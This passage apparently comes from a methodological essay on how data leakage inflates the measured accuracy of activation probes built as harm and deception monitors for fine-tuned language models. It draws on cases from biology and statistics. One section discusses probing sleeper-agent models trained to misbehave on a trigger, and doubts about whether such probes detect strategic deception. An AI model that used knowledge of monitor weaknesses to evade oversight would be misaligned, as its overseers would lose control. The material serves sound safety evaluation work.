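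A small fresh part gives an imprecise estimate. With 50 fresh prompts and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/50}$, or 4.2 points, about as large as the inflation in the example. The fresh part can also be easier or harder than the seen part for unrelated reasons. Magar and Schwartz avoided this by splitting at random, but a team that discovers an overlap afterwards can't assume its split is random. The alternative is to deliberately train models on contaminated data and measure how much the score rises, which *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls causal contamination analysis. This is the most direct measurement, but it takes a lot of compute. If every test example is seen, as in the team's pipeline, there is no fresh part to score, so the formula can't be used.

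AUROC doesn't average in this way, because it compares pairs of examples, and a pair can contain one seen and one fresh example. With half of each class seen, a random pair is equally likely to be seen–seen, seen–fresh, fresh–seen or fresh–fresh. Suppose that every seen harmful prompt scores 1, every seen harmless prompt scores 0, and the fresh prompts fall in between with an AUROC of 0.80. Every pair with a seen prompt in it is in the right order, so the reported AUROC is

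$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.80}{4} = 0.95$$

where averaging the two halves would give 0.90. Pooling can also lower the figure. If the seen harmful prompts score highest, followed by the seen harmless, the fresh harmful and the fresh harmless ones, then each half has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate has a similar problem, since the threshold depends on the mix of seen and fresh prompts. If half the harmless test prompts are seen and none of those trigger an alarm, a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless test prompts will flag 2% of fresh ones, giving the operator twice as many false alarms as planned.

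### Shared training data with a fresh test

If the team keeps its fine-tuned model, it can train the probe on all 2,000 prompts used to fine-tune the model and test it on 500 new prompts from the same source. This complete overlap in training data doesn't distort the score, because neither the model nor the probe has used the new prompts' labels.

The probe itself may be worse than one trained on fresh prompts, because it has learned from activations that look more separable than new ones will. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning made training and test activations less alike, though they saw a probe's accuracy drop in only one case.

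If the cross-validated accuracy in this pipeline is 99% and the accuracy on the 500 new prompts is 90%, the team should discard the first figure and keep the second. It can still keep the monitor, because a probe that is right on 90% of new prompts may be good enough for its purpose, whatever data was used to build it.

### Different examples from the same source

Suppose next that the team writes 100 templates, such as "How do I make ___ at home?", and fills each in 20 ways to get its 2,000 prompts. It splits the prompts at random, so no prompt is used in two stages, but nearly every template appears on both sides of the split. The test score then accurately measures performance on new fillings of the same 100 templates. Users don't write from templates, so the score is probably higher than the monitor will achieve on real traffic.

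When rewordings of the same source question appear in both the training and test sets, whether this counts as leakage depends on what the team claims. Kapoor and Narayanan treat any dependence between training and test examples as leakage, unless the claim concerns a population with the same dependence. One of their examples is a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images. The researchers put different images of the same patients in the training and test sets, but their claim was about new patients. Rewordings of one question are like images of one patient, and a team can keep each group on one side of the split.

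Grouping does not help when the whole dataset comes from one source. Suppose a language model wrote all the harmful prompts and customers wrote all the harmless ones. A probe can then score well on any split of the data by recognising the language model's style. Careful selection causes a milder version of this problem. Kapoor and Narayanan describe autism prediction research that left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose, and so produced overly optimistic results. A safety team does the same if it drops every prompt its annotators disagreed on.

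Fine-tuning can widen the difference between the source and real traffic. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that fine-tuning changes a model's activations less for sentences outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. If part of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts comes from fine-tuning, that separation may be weaker on prompts from other sources.

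One way to check whether an overlap distorts the score is to reword the test prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025), a paper about the failure of probes for malicious input to generalise, gives instructions for using a language model to change a request's phrases and sentence structure while keeping its meaning.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five open models on correct answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and another copy on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then trained honesty probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. The AUROC on TruthfulQA was at least 0.9997 for every model. Keeping all examples of a question in one fold lowered it by at most 0.02, so questions shared between folds were not the main reason for the high scores. The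 AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions.

Zolfaghari concludes that the probe depends largely on the wording of the questions. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the same probes scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on exam questions from another benchmark, which share even less wording with TruthfulQA. The two tests probably differ in some other way. Still, a cross-validated score close to 1 did not predict the weaker result on reworded questions.

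### Test text without its labels

A stage can also use the text of the test examples without their labels. The original training may have included the prompts as ordinary web text, or the team may have rescaled the activations using the averages of all 2,000 prompts. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, treats such steps as safe because they ignore the labels and so give the features no unfair advantage. Its example is picking the 1,000 features that vary most across all the data before cross-validating.

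Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, simulated this example with a linear regression on the selected features and found that the selection can bias the estimate considerably. A feature may vary enough to be selected because a few test examples have extreme values, so the regression's error on those examples can differ from its error on new ones. The bias can go in either direction, depending on the data, the regression and the sample sizes. The simulations used few examples relative to the number of features, such as 15 to 45 training examples with 100 features. Safety probes often have a similar imbalance, with thousands of entries per activation vector and only a few thousand labels.

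For language models the effect seems to be much smaller. In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) pretrained two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, on up to 500 unlabelled texts for each of 25 text classification tasks. These were either the test texts or different texts from the same source. Dubey then fine-tuned each model on 50 or 100 labelled examples and tested it. Pretraining on the different texts raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points on average. Using the test texts instead changed accuracy by less than half a point, sometimes up and sometimes down. Mistral 7B, a larger model that Dubey tested without labelled training examples, also showed no inflation.

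The comparison with different texts from the same source is important. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, adding either the test texts alone or the texts with prompts and answers to the training data. On a reading comprehension test, the texts alone raised the score from 9.1 to 9.8, and the texts with answers raised it to 11.5. But on a two-way sentiment test of film reviews, the texts alone raised accuracy from 48% to 55%, more than the texts with answers did. The comparison models had received no additional text, so the gain may come from extra practice on film reviews, which would help just as much on new reviews. The models also scored close to chance on this test, so small changes could have moved their scores.

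A single experiment can easily mislead. Dubey repeated each comparison 20 to 100 times with different samples, and calculated that with one sample per task the analysis would have found a significant bias in one direction or the other about 47% of the time. Detecting contamination also doesn't establish that a score is inflated. One detection tool flagged a model that Dubey had pretrained on test texts, although the model's accuracy showed no measurable inflation.

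For a probe, a sensible policy is to compute averages and scaling factors from the training folds only, as Zolfaghari did, because this takes no extra work and keeps the test data out of those values. Unlabelled prompts in the original training data are a smaller worry, but a team should check that they really were unlabelled. Public datasets often print the label next to the prompt, and a model trained on such a file was trained on both. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) ranks exposure to test-set labels as the most harmful kind of contamination and considers an experiment with it completely invalid.

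### Fine-tuning on the same concept

Finally, suppose the team fine-tunes on 1,000 prompts and uses the other 1,000, from unrelated sources, to train and test the probe. The stages then share only the annotators' definition of harm, and no prompts, templates or generators.

People disagree about whether a probe's score is still informative when the model was fine-tuned on the same labels. A critic can call the score circular because fine-tuning pushed harmful and harmless prompts apart, so the probe's success shows only that the fine-tuning worked. An operator can reply that users will talk to the fine-tuned model. If its activations separate harmful from harmless prompts that no stage has used, the probe works as a monitor, wherever the separation came from.

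The operator is right about leakage. The model's weights store what it learned about harm in general, and they will process every new prompt. Only what it learned about particular prompts won't carry over, and testing on new prompts excludes that.

The critic's objection does apply to claims about the original model. Before fine-tuning, Zolfaghari's probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.84. Zolfaghari therefore reads the near-perfect scores after fine-tuning as evidence that training reorganised the activations, not that the model knows the right answer and suppresses it. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell the copies apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more. The direction that separated these copies had little in common with the honesty direction, so this effect probably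 explains only a small part of the main result. The problem arises only in designs where each label belongs to a different copy of the model.

Even when the original model is probed too, the comparison can mislead if the probe reads only one token. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then probed it for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. In the upper layers, fine-tuning raised the probe's accuracy by 4.7 points when the probe read only the first token, but by 1.5 points when it read the average of all tokens. Much of the apparent gain came from information that the original model already encoded at other tokens.

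A probe can also find a distinction that was already present before training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on sentences that were all in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Probes could still read tense from these models with 78% to 83% accuracy, about as well as from models trained on mixed tenses. Accuracy was only 60% to 63% when the models started from random word vectors, so most of the tense information came from the word vectors the original models started with.

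The critic has a stronger case when researchers fine-tune a model to misbehave and use it as a stand-in for models that might deceive on their own. Researchers at Anthropic probed "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They built the probes without using the triggers, from generic pairs such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. The probes worked well across several models and triggers. Anthropic attributes this to how clearly these models' activations show whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour, and leaves open whether the same would hold for a model that became deceptive without such training.

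Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that sleeper agents deceive strategically. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not what it believes, so a sleeper agent may only have acquired a reflex. If so, a probe's score on fresh prompts would accurately measure how well it detects reflexes, but not how well it detects strategic deception. But they accept that a detector for some well-specified behaviour of current models would be useful whether or not that behaviour is strategic, which is close to the operator's position.

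A shared concept can still be a problem for an operator, because a probe on a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful prompts may mostly detect whether the model is about to refuse. Suppose that the model refuses 950 of 1,000 fresh harmful prompts and answers 50, and that the probe flags 940 of the refused prompts and 10 of the answered ones. The probe's overall recall of 95% is accurate, but its recall is only 20% on the prompts that the model answers, where a monitor is most needed. A team can check for this by reporting recall separately on the harmful prompts that its model fails to refuse.

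## How large the error has been in documented cases

Biologists and medical researchers combined fitted stages long before anyone trained a safety probe. In several of their published cases, an earlier stage had used the test labels, or appears to have done so. In the most striking case, classifiers seemed to recognise cancers from microbes that were not in the samples.

### Cancer signatures from absent microbes

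In 2020, a group at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that different cancers contain different microbes. The group used 17,625 samples of 33 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of sequenced tumours, normal tissue and blood. It kept the short stretches of sequence, called reads, that had not matched the human genome, assigned them to microbes with the program Kraken, and counted the reads from each of 1,993 genera. It then normalised the counts to remove batch effects, which are differences between laboratories that affect such counts. Finally, it trained classifiers to tell each cancer type from all the others, and most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate.

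In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) became suspicious because many of the genera that the classifiers relied on made no biological sense, including some that live only in the ocean or in extreme environments. They therefore compared the values for these genera before and after normalisation.

The classifier for adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, gave the most weight to Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp. Before normalisation, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from this virus, and it had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 carcinomas had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A rule that flags every sample at or below this value finds 90% of the carcinomas with a false positive rate of about 0.4%. For head and neck cancer, the most heavily weighted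 genus was Mulikevirus, which had no reads in any of the 906 samples. After normalisation, the 70 normal tissue samples had lower values than nearly all of the 693 tumours.

Gihawi and colleagues tested how well classifiers could perform using only the normalised values. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero. Because the raw counts were identical for every tumour, any classifier trained on them would have an AUROC of 0.5. They then replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original study's code. The resulting classifiers had a median recall of 94% and a median false positive rate of 10%, and performed at least as well as the published classifiers for 14 of the 32 cancer types tested.

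The study's other error came earlier in the pipeline and did not involve labels. Many of the reads counted as microbial were human. The first comparison with the human genome had missed them, and Kraken then matched them to unfinished bacterial genomes contaminated with human DNA. In 156 bladder cancer samples, the study had reported an average of 560,000 reads per sample from the bacterium Streptococcus, and Gihawi and colleagues found 36. This error invalidates the biological claim but does not necessarily inflate a test score. A classifier that picked up differences in miscounted human DNA might still work on new patients whose samples went through the same steps.

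Researchers still dispute how the normalised values came to reflect cancer type. Gihawi and colleagues suggest that the normalisation may have used the labels, but say they don't know exactly where it went wrong. The original group replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) that the normalisation never had access to cancer type. They also trained classifiers separately on data from each of seven sequencing centres, and the raw and normalised counts gave equivalent AUROCs.

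This is good evidence that normalisation added little within a centre, but weaker evidence about the pooled data. If most samples of one cancer type came from one centre, an adjustment specific to that centre would also mark the cancer type, and a classifier trained on all centres together could use the mark. Within a single centre, every sample has the same mark, so it can't help a classifier.

Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, offer an innocent explanation. (Both are also co-authors of the original group's reply.) The total number of reads in a sample is arbitrary, so analysts often divide each microbe's share by the geometric mean of all the shares in the sample and take the logarithm. Since zero has no logarithm, they first add a small constant $c$. An absent microbe then gets the value

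$$\log \frac{c}{g(x)}$$

where $g(x)$ is the geometric mean for sample $x$. This value depends on all the other microbes in the sample. If one cancer type tends to have a less diverse mixture, the value for an absent microbe will differ for that type, although nobody used a label. A new patient's sample would go through the same calculation, so this isn't leakage.

Austin and Korem applied this transformation to four genera that Gihawi and colleagues had singled out. Three became associated with cancer type, but the fourth, Mulikevirus, did not. Austin and Korem say they have shown only that the evidence for leakage is insufficient, not that the study is free of it. In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) defended the re-analysis, saying that they had refuted a claim that the re-analysis does not contain. Austin and Korem also do not explain why 71 carcinomas have a value identical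 to nine decimal places, which this transformation would not be expected to produce because geometric means differ from sample to sample.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors (Retraction Watch, *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article*, 2024). The notice says that expert review confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. It doesn't say which of the two errors was decisive. By then other papers had cited the study 610 times, and more than a dozen had reused its data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin have since retracted one of the papers that reused the data, explaining in *Retraction Note* (2025) that they could not reproduce their results when they re-analysed their data with an updated pipeline.

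Whether cancers have distinctive microbes at all is a separate, open question. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, extended the re-analysis to 5,734 samples of 25 cancer types, and their conclusions reinforce the earlier ones. But *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* compares newer datasets from both sides of the dispute and finds some agreement. For about 20 of 24 cancer types, one dataset's list of microbes was more similar to the other's list for the same cancer than to lists for other cancers. Both datasets come from the same archive, though, so contamination in the original samples could explain some of this agreement.

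### Batch correction that preserves group differences

Some methods of batch correction use the labels explicitly. Suppose a laboratory measures treated and untreated cells in several batches, and most of the treated cells are in one batch. Subtracting each batch's average would also remove part of the treatment's effect. To avoid this, many researchers estimate the batch effects and the treatment effect together, subtract only the batch effects, and then test the adjusted data for differences between treated and untreated cells as if they had all come from one batch.

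Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, show that this makes the results look more certain than they are. The estimated batch effects contain errors, and subtracting them shifts whole batches by the wrong amount. If treated and untreated cells are unevenly spread over the batches, the shifts create differences between the two groups. With $n_{iA}$ treated and $n_{iB}$ untreated samples in batch $i$, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ in total, the two relevant quantities are

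$$\nu = \sum_i \frac{n_{iA}\,n_{iB}}{n_{iA} + n_{iB}}, \qquad \nu_0 = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

The estimated treatment effect has variance $\sigma^2/\nu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single measurement. A test that ignores the batches uses $\sigma^2/\nu_0$ instead.

For example, suppose one batch has 10 treated and 50 untreated samples, and a second has the reverse. Then $\nu$ is 16.7 and $\nu_0$ is 30, so the true variance is 1.8 times what the test assumes. A gene that doesn't respond to the treatment passes a 5% significance test about 14% of the time. With 1,200 samples in the same proportions, the ratio is still 1.8, so collecting more data doesn't help.

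Nygaard and colleagues encountered the problem while correcting their own unbalanced dataset. To confirm it, they replaced the measurements in a software manual's example with random numbers, kept the batch and group assignments, and still got far too many small p-values. They then re-analysed a study comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the main treatments. Following the study's description, they found 2,011 genes that differed between the two drugs. When they left the data unadjusted and accounted for batch in the final test, they found 11. The 2,011 is not the study's published figure, because the study processed the raw data differently.

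In a second, more balanced dataset, the number of significant results fell from 1,003 to 377. The formula gives a variance ratio of only 1.06 for that design, and Nygaard and colleagues saw no huge difference between the two sets of p-values. Counting the results that pass a cutoff can evidently make a modest difference look large.

These figures concern significance tests, not a classifier's accuracy, but a safety team could make a similar mistake. Suppose the team merges prompts from several public datasets and wants to remove differences in style between them. If it estimates each dataset's effect on the activations while preserving the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, it has used every label before training the probe.

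### Choosing features on all the data

In 2002, Christophe Ambroise and Geoffrey McLachlan showed that real studies of gene activity had the same flaw as the Stanford simulation, because researchers selected genes using data from all the patients before cross-validating. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* calls this the most severe form of information leak in the field and notes that a fairly large number of publications still contained it after it was well known. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* cites an experiment in which this flaw produced perfect classification of completely fake data.

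A team can make this error with activations by using the labels to choose which entries the probe reads before cross-validating it. With coin-flip labels for 2,000 prompts and activation vectors of 3,584 independent entries, the 100 entries that correlate best with the labels have chance correlations of about 0.057 on average. A probe that adds up all 100, each with the sign of its correlation, is correct about 72% of the time in cross-validation. With only 200 prompts, the chance correlations are about 0.18 and the probe is correct about 97% of the time. Real activation entries are correlated with each other, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of available entries and shrink with the number of labels.

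On real data, the average effect is much smaller. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured many kinds of leakage on 2,047 public tabular datasets for binary classification. On 72 datasets with an ordinary ratio of features to rows, selecting features using all the rows raised the AUROC by only 0.001. On 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten rows, it raised the AUROC by 0.018 on average and by up to 0.10. The team's 2,000 prompts, with 3,584 entries each, would give nearly 18 features per ten rows.

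### Brain scans and five kinds of leakage

For most published errors, nobody knows what the score would have been without the error. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* by adding errors on purpose, one at a time, to a correct pipeline. The pipeline predicts a person's traits from a scan of how strongly activity in different brain regions is linked. Inside each training fold, it selects the 5% most useful connections and fits a regularised linear regression to them.

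The table gives results for one dataset of 424 to 605 young people. The first row shows the correlation between predicted and actual values in the correct pipeline, and the other rows show how much each error changed it. Matrix reasoning is a visual puzzle test.

| Pipeline | Attention problems | Matrix reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Connections selected on all participants | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
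| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives split between training and test | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Scanner site corrected on all participants | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Covariates removed on all participants | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

In the correct pipeline, brain connectivity did not predict attention problems. With leaky selection, the correlation was 0.48, which a researcher would probably have published as a moderate effect. The two errors that seriously distorted the results both used the test participants' trait values, either to choose the connections or, through the duplicates, to fit the regression.

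These two errors inflated the result more when there was less real signal. This fits the limit found for two regressions, where the inflation can't exceed the true error rate. Leakage can therefore mislead a safety team most on the tasks where probes are weakest, such as detecting subtle deception.

Using data from all participants to remove the effects of covariates (other variables that might distort the comparison) lowered the score, so leakage can also make a model look worse than it is. Splitting relatives between the training and test sets had little effect, but 471 of the 605 participants had no relatives in the study. In a larger dataset cut down to 563 pairs of twins, splitting relatives this way raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.04. Prompts written from shared templates are more like the twin dataset, since every prompt has others closely related to it.

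Rosenblatt and colleagues found similar patterns in three other datasets, and leaky selection had the least effect in the largest, which had almost 8,000 participants. They also drew smaller samples to see how much the effect of leakage could vary between studies. With 100 participants from the largest dataset, splitting relatives between training and test data changed the correlation for matrix reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. If a team with 100 labelled prompts removes an overlap once and sees no difference, it therefore can't conclude that the overlap is harmless.

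### How widespread the errors are

Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list of papers that report leakage in research that uses machine learning. The latest version, from May 2024, lists 41 papers that identify errors in 648 studies across 30 fields, up from 329 studies in 17 fields in 2022. At least nine of the 41 papers mention selecting features on training and test data together.

The list includes only literatures in which somebody found errors, so it can't show how common leakage is. It also doesn't measure how much each error inflated a score. Still, some reviews on the list found errors in most of the studies they examined, such as 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and 156 of 171 in research on law.

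Kapoor and Narayanan measured the error in four papers that predict civil wars. Each paper had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older method. When Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the errors, the complex models were not substantially better. In one paper, the inputs included stand-ins for the outcome. The other three mishandled missing values. One filled in the training and test data together, and two misused a dataset that somebody had already filled in. Filling in missing values uses the test labels if the outcome is among the columns used to guess them, though many people think of this step as routine preparation.

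### Stages with and without labels

Roth's experiments let us compare steps that use labels with steps that do not. In each experiment, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation twice on the same folds, once correctly and once with a single error, and recorded the difference in AUROC. The typical dataset had about 1,900 rows and 18 features.

| Step fitted on all rows, including test rows | Uses labels | Average change in AUROC |
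|---|---|---|
| Scaling the features | No | 0.000 |
| Compressing the features (principal component analysis) | No | +0.001 |
| Replacing each category with an arbitrary whole number | No | +0.0006 |
| Replacing each category with the average label of its rows | Yes | +0.021 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because both steps turn categories such as a person's occupation into numbers. The average inflation was about 35 times as large for the step that uses labels, although Roth did not use exactly the same datasets for both. Even on samples of 50 rows, scaling raised the AUROC by only 0.005.

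Scaling adjusts every row using two numbers per feature, an average and a spread. Including a test row when calculating these numbers changes them slightly, but the change affects all rows in the same way, whatever their labels. A linear classifier can cancel it by adjusting its weights and constant, apart from any effect of regularisation.

When a category is replaced by the average label of its $m$ rows, each row's own label makes up $1/m$ of that average, while a new row's label contributes nothing to it. This share is the leverage from the least squares example, and a least squares fit on the categories alone would produce exactly these averages. If a category has only one row, the feature equals the label. If it has 100 rows, each row's own label contributes 1%.

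Fine-tuning on harm labels is much more like averaging labels than scaling, because it moves each seen prompt's activations towards that prompt's own label. But checking whether a step received the labels is not always enough. In the cancer study, the group says the normalisation never received cancer type, but sequencing centre may have partly substituted for it. A safety team would have a similar problem if it corrected for the source of its prompts and one source supplied nearly all the harmful ones.

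Roth also duplicated some of the test rows in the training data, so that the classifier could learn their labels directly. This inflated scores more for classifiers with more capacity to memorise single rows. With 10% duplicates, the average inflation, divided by its standard deviation across datasets, was 0.37 for naive Bayes, 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.90 for random forests, and 1.11 for decision trees of unlimited size, which can fit every training row exactly. In plain AUROC, the inflation for decision trees exceeded that for logistic regression by 0.011 with 5% duplicates and by 0.064 with 30%.

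In a related experiment, Roth balanced two classes by copying rows of the rarer one, a common method, but did so before splitting the data, so copies of the same row could end up on both sides of the split. This inflated the AUROC by 0.247 with 50 rows but by only 0.069 with 2,000.

These numbers are not estimates for a safety probe. Roth tested no neural networks, but expects those trained without explicit regularisation to be at least as vulnerable to duplicates as random forests. Roth calls it an open question whether the results extend to text or images. A typical dataset in the collection had 18 features, while an activation vector has thousands, and a fine-tuned language model has far more capacity to memorise than any classifier Roth used. The reason that labels matter still applies to probes, because it depends only on whether a stage has used a test example's own label. The effect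 may differ in size, and could well be much larger for activations than the 0.021 Roth found for averaged labels.

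## Splitting the data and cross-fitting

A team can keep test prompts' labels out of every stage by deciding, before fitting anything, which prompts each stage may use. The simplest rule is to use each prompt for only one purpose. If labels are too scarce for that, the team can fit an earlier stage several times, leaving out different prompts each time. Statisticians developed this method for models that pass on a single score, and it needs some changes for models that pass on activations.

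### The four-way split

The default procedure has four steps.

1. Put prompts that share a source question, template, conversation or author into one group. If one prompt shares a template with a second, and the second shares an author with a third, all three belong together.
2. Assign whole groups at random to representation, probe, selection or test data, with about the same share of harmful prompts in each.
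3. Fine-tune the model on the representation data, train the probe on the probe data, and choose the layer, settings and threshold on the selection data.
4. Fix everything and run the monitor on the test data once.

The team can make the random assignment with a hash, a fixed function that turns text into a number that looks random. Roth divided a collection of datasets into two halves by hashing each dataset's name and source. If the team hashes group identifiers, a new wording of an old question automatically goes into the same set as the original.

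Identifiers can miss some copies, so the team should also compare the texts themselves. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes models trained to judge recorded sessions, with 200 sessions held out for testing. A later check found that 56 of them overlapped the training data. Half of these had been in an earlier training set, and the other half had the same content as a training session with a different identifier. Without the 56, the trained judges' accuracy was 1.5 to 3.8 points lower. This drop is weak evidence that the judges had memorised anything, because the overlapping sessions were also easier. On one task, a model without this training was right on 83.9% of the overlapping sessions and 68.1% of the others, so removing the overlap lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points. A team that checks for overlaps before training doesn't have to work out whether such a drop comes from leakage or from losing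 easier sessions.

Suppose the team's 2,000 prompts are five wordings each of 400 questions. One reasonable allocation is the following.

| Set | Questions | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Representation data | 160 | 800 |
| Probe data | 100 | 500 |
| Selection data | 40 | 200 |
| Test data | 100 | 500 |

If the monitor is right on 90% of the test prompts, and its errors are independent of each other, the standard error of that figure is

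$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} = 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 87% to 93%. To halve the standard error, the team would need 2,000 test prompts.

A monitor's errors on different wordings of the same question are probably correlated. If $m$ is the number of prompts per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between the monitor's errors on two prompts in the same group, the variance is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five wordings per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2 and the standard error rises to 2.0 points. With 25 templates filled in 20 ways each, the test set would still have 500 prompts, but the standard error would be 3.5 points. Writing new questions therefore improves the test more than rewording existing ones.

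The split also leaves fewer labels for the probe. Under Wu and Wei's formula for a seven-billion-parameter model, a probe would have an AUROC of 0.61 if trained on 500 labels and 0.74 if trained on 2,000. These estimates are probably too low for a fine-tuned model, because training on the 800 representation prompts should already have moved the representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart. Experiments on retraining the last layer of a network suggest that a few hundred well-chosen examples can be enough.

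### Retraining the last layer on seen or fresh examples

Training a probe on the same data as the model doesn't distort its score on fresh test prompts, but it may make the probe worse. Researchers have tested this by retraining a classifier's last layer, which acts as a linear probe, while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the label. In Waterbirds, most landbirds appear in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. The task in MultiNLI is to classify how two sentences are related, and in CivilComments it is to classify whether an online comment is toxic. A normally trained network relies on the clue and does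 badly on the rare groups that contradict it, such as waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group, taken either from the network's own training set or from a held-out set. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group.

| Dataset | Before retraining | Retrained on reused data | Retrained on held-out data |
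|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 90.2 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 71.5 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 58.0 | 70.1 |

Held-out data gave the better result on all four datasets, but the held-out and training sets also differ in size and composition. On Waterbirds, the smallest group has 56 images in the training set and 133 in the held-out set, so a balanced held-out sample is more than twice as large. That could explain some of the 2.7-point gain. On CelebA, the smallest group has 1,387 images in the training set and 182 in the held-out set, but the last layer still did 7.6 points better when trained on held-out data, with roughly an eighth as much balanced data.

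Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, training the last layer on the original training set both times. The rest of the network had trained either on that whole set or on the set without its rare groups, whose examples were then new to the network when the last layer trained on them. Holding out the rare groups in this way raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments, and from 71.5% to 73.0% on MultiNLI. It made no real difference on Waterbirds (90.2% and 89.9%). These gains came even though the rest of the network had less training data.

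The likely cause is that activations for examples the model was trained on differ from those for new examples of the same kind, which also inflates a probe's score. When Kirichenko and colleagues plotted activations for Waterbirds, the rare groups had clearly shifted between the reused training data and the test data, but they coincided between the held-out data and the test data.

Holding out data had a mixed effect on average accuracy. Compared with reusing data, it raised accuracy slightly on CelebA, from 90.6% to 91.3%, but lowered it on Waterbirds, from 97.0% to 94.2%, and on CivilComments, from 92.0% to 87.2%. A safety team may still prefer the held-out version, even if not every measure improves, because the harmful prompts that matter most are often atypical.

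Holding out even a small share of the data can help. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) trained networks on a random 95% of the same four datasets, then retrained the last layer on the remaining 5%, which is about 240 images for Waterbirds. Compared with training on all the data without retraining the last layer, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on three datasets. It lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, possibly because the network needed the held-out 5%.

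This shows that holding out a little data can help more than it hurts, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh examples, because LaBonte and colleagues did not compare retraining on held-out data with retraining on 5% of the data the network had already used. Class balance also mattered a great deal. When they retrained on a held-out part of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.9% without balancing blond and non-blond people and 73.7% with balancing. LaBonte and colleagues say they can't explain why retraining on a random 5% helps, since that part contains the same misleading clues as the rest. Hill and colleagues later tested neural collapse as an explanation but, as described earlier, did not find strong neural collapse.

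Skipping fine-tuning would leave every label available for the probe, but it can hurt performance more than splitting the labels does. On CelebA, a last layer trained on a network that had not been fine-tuned on the task reached 73.1%, 15 points less than with fine-tuning. On Waterbirds the difference was only 4 points. Using some of the labels to train the representation can therefore be worthwhile, depending on how useful the original model's features already are for the task.

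### Cross-fitting

With only a few hundred labels, four separate sets may all be too small. Cross-fitting lets every label serve in more than one stage. The team fits the earlier stage several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data, so that every example gets a score from a model that was not fitted to its label.

The method comes from stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992 as a way to combine several models. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 1999) sets out the procedure. The steps below apply it to a case where the first stage is a fine-tuned model and the second combines that model's score with a keyword filter.

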